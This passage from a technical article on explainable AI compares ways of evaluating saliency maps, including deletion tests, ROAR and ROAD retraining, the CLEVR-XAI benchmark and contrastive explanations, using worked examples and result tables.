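Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore the highest-ranked regions first, as in AHA's training. The score is usually the area under the class-probability curve.

The two-pixel model shows which question these tests assume a saliency method answers. Its filter is (1, −1), so its output for the image (3, 2) is 1. The table shows how far the output drops when we replace one pixel.

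| Replacement value | Drop after replacing the left pixel | Drop after replacing the right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |

In a linear model, the drop in output from deleting a pixel is the pixel's weight times its difference from the replacement value. Integrated gradients would give the same attribution with the replacement value as its baseline. With a replacement value of 0 or 2, a deletion test should remove the left pixel first, but with a value of 4 it should remove the right one. The correct removal order therefore depends on the replacement value, just as the attribution depends on the baseline.

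The sensitivity is (1, −1) in every row. It correctly describes small changes, but a deletion test makes large ones. A fairer test would change pixel values slightly, as in the experiments of Bilodeau et al. Deletion isn't a direct test of signal either, since it also makes suppressor variables look important. Even for attribution, deletion tests only the order of the regions.

In a real network, a replacement can also create an image unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured the effect on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. The black and white replacements were outside the test scans' brightness range. Another replacement used each scan's own minimum brightness. Attention masking instead removed patches from the network's attention calculation, leaving the brightness unchanged. The table shows the area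 under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses the gradients of the class score.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
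| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random removal, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered where they were.

The study also separated maps made for a particular class from maps that are the same for every class, such as attention rollout. When the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout at 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its maps being specific to the class being explained. These results come from a single network with an accuracy of 57%, so the ranking may not carry over to better classifiers, but the fill-in value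 could affect results in other studies too.

The fill-in value may also help explain why deletion and randomization tests disagree. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred versions. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But blurring mainly removes edges and texture, which Guided Backprop highlights regardless of the class, so an edge detector would have been a useful control.

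### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the accuracy a network loses because information was removed from the accuracy it loses because the altered images are unlike its training data. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average color in both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

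Retraining makes a large difference to accuracy when pixels are removed. After 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images were removed at random, the original ResNet-50 was right only 0.5% of the time, while a retrained one was right 63.5% of the time. Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%.

Hooker and colleagues used the gradient, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients as examples of the sensitivity, signal and attribution families. On ImageNet, a bird dataset and a food dataset, all three did worse than random removal and no better than an edge detector. With 90% of the pixels removed, their accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, both did far better than random removal.

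Just squaring the scores moved the three basic methods from below random to slightly above it, which suggests that the ranking procedure matters. A derivative of −10 marks a very influential pixel, but ranking by signed value puts that pixel near the bottom.

ROAR doesn't measure what the original network relied on, as its own validation example shows. The synthetic data have 16 inputs:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10.

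The sign of z gives the class, η is a distractor and ε is independent noise. The vector a is nonzero only for the first four of the 16 inputs, while d has random values for all of them. Hooker and colleagues counted only those four as informative. When they removed the other 12 first and didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, which they considered a false alarm. When they did retrain it, accuracy fell only once they started removing the informative inputs.

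But the original linear model can use those 12 inputs to cancel η, so removing them disrupts that model. A retrained model can cancel η using the remaining four. ROAR thus measures which information the remaining inputs can't replace. This is closer to the signal question than to attribution, but it is not the same. In the two-pixel example, ROAR would also count the right pixel as important, since no other pixel records the disturbance separately.

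The shape of the removed area can also leak information. If the missing pixels trace a bird's outline, a retrained network can recognize the bird from the gaps. ROAD, a later version of the test, is designed to reduce this leakage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR and ROAD both favor blurry maps. They blurred maps from several methods without using the network or the image. The blurring couldn't add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

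This finding alone isn't decisive, because blurring can make information that is already in a noisy map easier to use. Their comparison of two random masks is stronger evidence. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither mask contains information about the network, but scattered missing pixels are easier to infer from their neighbors.

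This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed. It may also have affected the results in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). In that paper, Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth by construction, did well on ROAR, while integrated gradients did poorly despite being complete. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps along with the scores.

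### Who decides the right answer?

Tests with known answers don't require altering images or retraining networks. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used a network that answers questions about rendered shapes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A correct saliency map for that question highlights that sphere. The network was 98.2% accurate on questions about a single object, so it had clearly learned to find the right one.

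The benchmark has 39,761 such questions and 100,000 that are more complex, for which the relevant objects can be defined in several ways. One of its scores is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the outline. The table gives the average for questions about one object.

| Method | Share inside the target object |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, gray baseline | 0.71 |
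| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.27 |

The two results for integrated gradients show how the definition of the right answer can favor a baseline. The background is gray in every picture. Integrated gradients can give it credit for the difference between gray and black when the baseline is black, but gives it almost none when the baseline is a matching gray. The benchmark counts all credit for the background as an error, so the black baseline scores badly even if its attributions are exact.

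The definition can also penalize correct sensitivities. If another sphere's color shifted toward cyan, the network might confuse that sphere with the target. The derivatives at that sphere's pixels could therefore be large, but the benchmark would count them as errors.

The scoring procedure changes the maps too. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning the three color values into one positive number, and used the benchmark itself to choose the best one for each method. The best choices for this score squared the values. Suppose one pixel inside the object has an attribution of 3 and three pixels outside have 1 each. Half of the total is inside, but after squaring, the share inside is 9/12, or 75%. The benchmark score therefore doesn't show how the class score divides among the pixels.

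They checked their definition on questions about color, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The results hardly changed, which supports using the object as the ground truth. But the best LRP setting used the z+ rule, and Sixt and Landgraf found that this rule highlights the right object even when explaining a wrong answer.

A benchmark built on synthetic data still needs a definition of which inputs count as relevant. In the example with 16 inputs, the designers marked only those that contain z. A gradient map that correctly reported the weights on all 16 would be marked wrong on 12 of them. If the designers had marked every input that the model uses, a map of the signal would miss 12. The first benchmark is a valid test of signal methods, and the second would be a valid test of sensitivity methods.

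### Why this class and not that one?

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose sorting saliency maps by what the user wants to know in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. A pointwise map answers "Why husky?", while a contrastive map answers "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". They also separate questions about a single class from questions about a group of classes, such as "Why dog?". They classify Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients as pointwise, although the three measure different things.

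The distinction cuts across the three families, because each family can explain either a class score or its lead over another score:

| Family | Why cat? | Why cat and not dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How small changes affect the cat score | How small changes affect the cat score's lead |
| Signal | What varies in the image with the cat score | What varies in the image with the lead |
| Attribution | How the cat score divides among the pixels | How the lead divides among the pixels |

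For example, suppose a cat score of 5 divides into (4, 1) and a dog score of 2 divides into (3, −1), both measured from a baseline where the scores are zero. The cat score's lead of 3 then divides into (1, 2). The first pixel contributes more to the cat score, but the second contributes more to the lead over dog. A pointwise map could therefore score badly on a contrastive test even if it were exact.

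Elisha and colleagues also introduce four tests for contrastive and group explanations. All four remove pixels, so they share the problems of deletion tests. One test removes increasingly large parts of the regions that favor the runner-up over the predicted class, and averages the predicted class's remaining lead. On this test, using ImageNet and a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and integrated gradients scored 13.5.

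A map can score high on this test without marking any evidence for the runner-up. If the predicted class starts with a lead of 0.8 and the map marks only empty sky, removing the sky may leave the lead at 0.8, which is a high score. Subtracting the original lead would fix this, since only an increase would then count.

The following table shows which families each test suits. The same entries apply to contrastive maps if the test measures the lead instead of a single class score.

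| Test | What it measures | Sensitivity | Signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing weights or labels | Whether the map depends on what the network learned | Fair as a yes-or-no check | Fair as a yes-or-no check, though a small change may be correct | Fair as a yes-or-no check if the signs are kept |
| Small changes to pixel values | How the score responds near the image | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
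| Deletion and insertion | How replacing regions changes the prediction | Unfair, because the changes are large | Unfair, because suppressors count | Fair for the order of regions if the fill-in value matches the baseline |
| ROAR | Which information the remaining pixels can't replace | Unfair | Partly fair, but redundancy and mask shape affect the score | Unfair |
| CLEVR-XAI | How much of the map lies on the target object | Unfair if other objects can affect the answer | Fair if the object contains all the evidence | Fair only with a baseline that matches the background |
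| Synthetic data with marked signal inputs | Whether the map finds the inputs that carry the signal | Unfair if the model uses suppressors | Fair | Fair only if the baseline contains the distractor |
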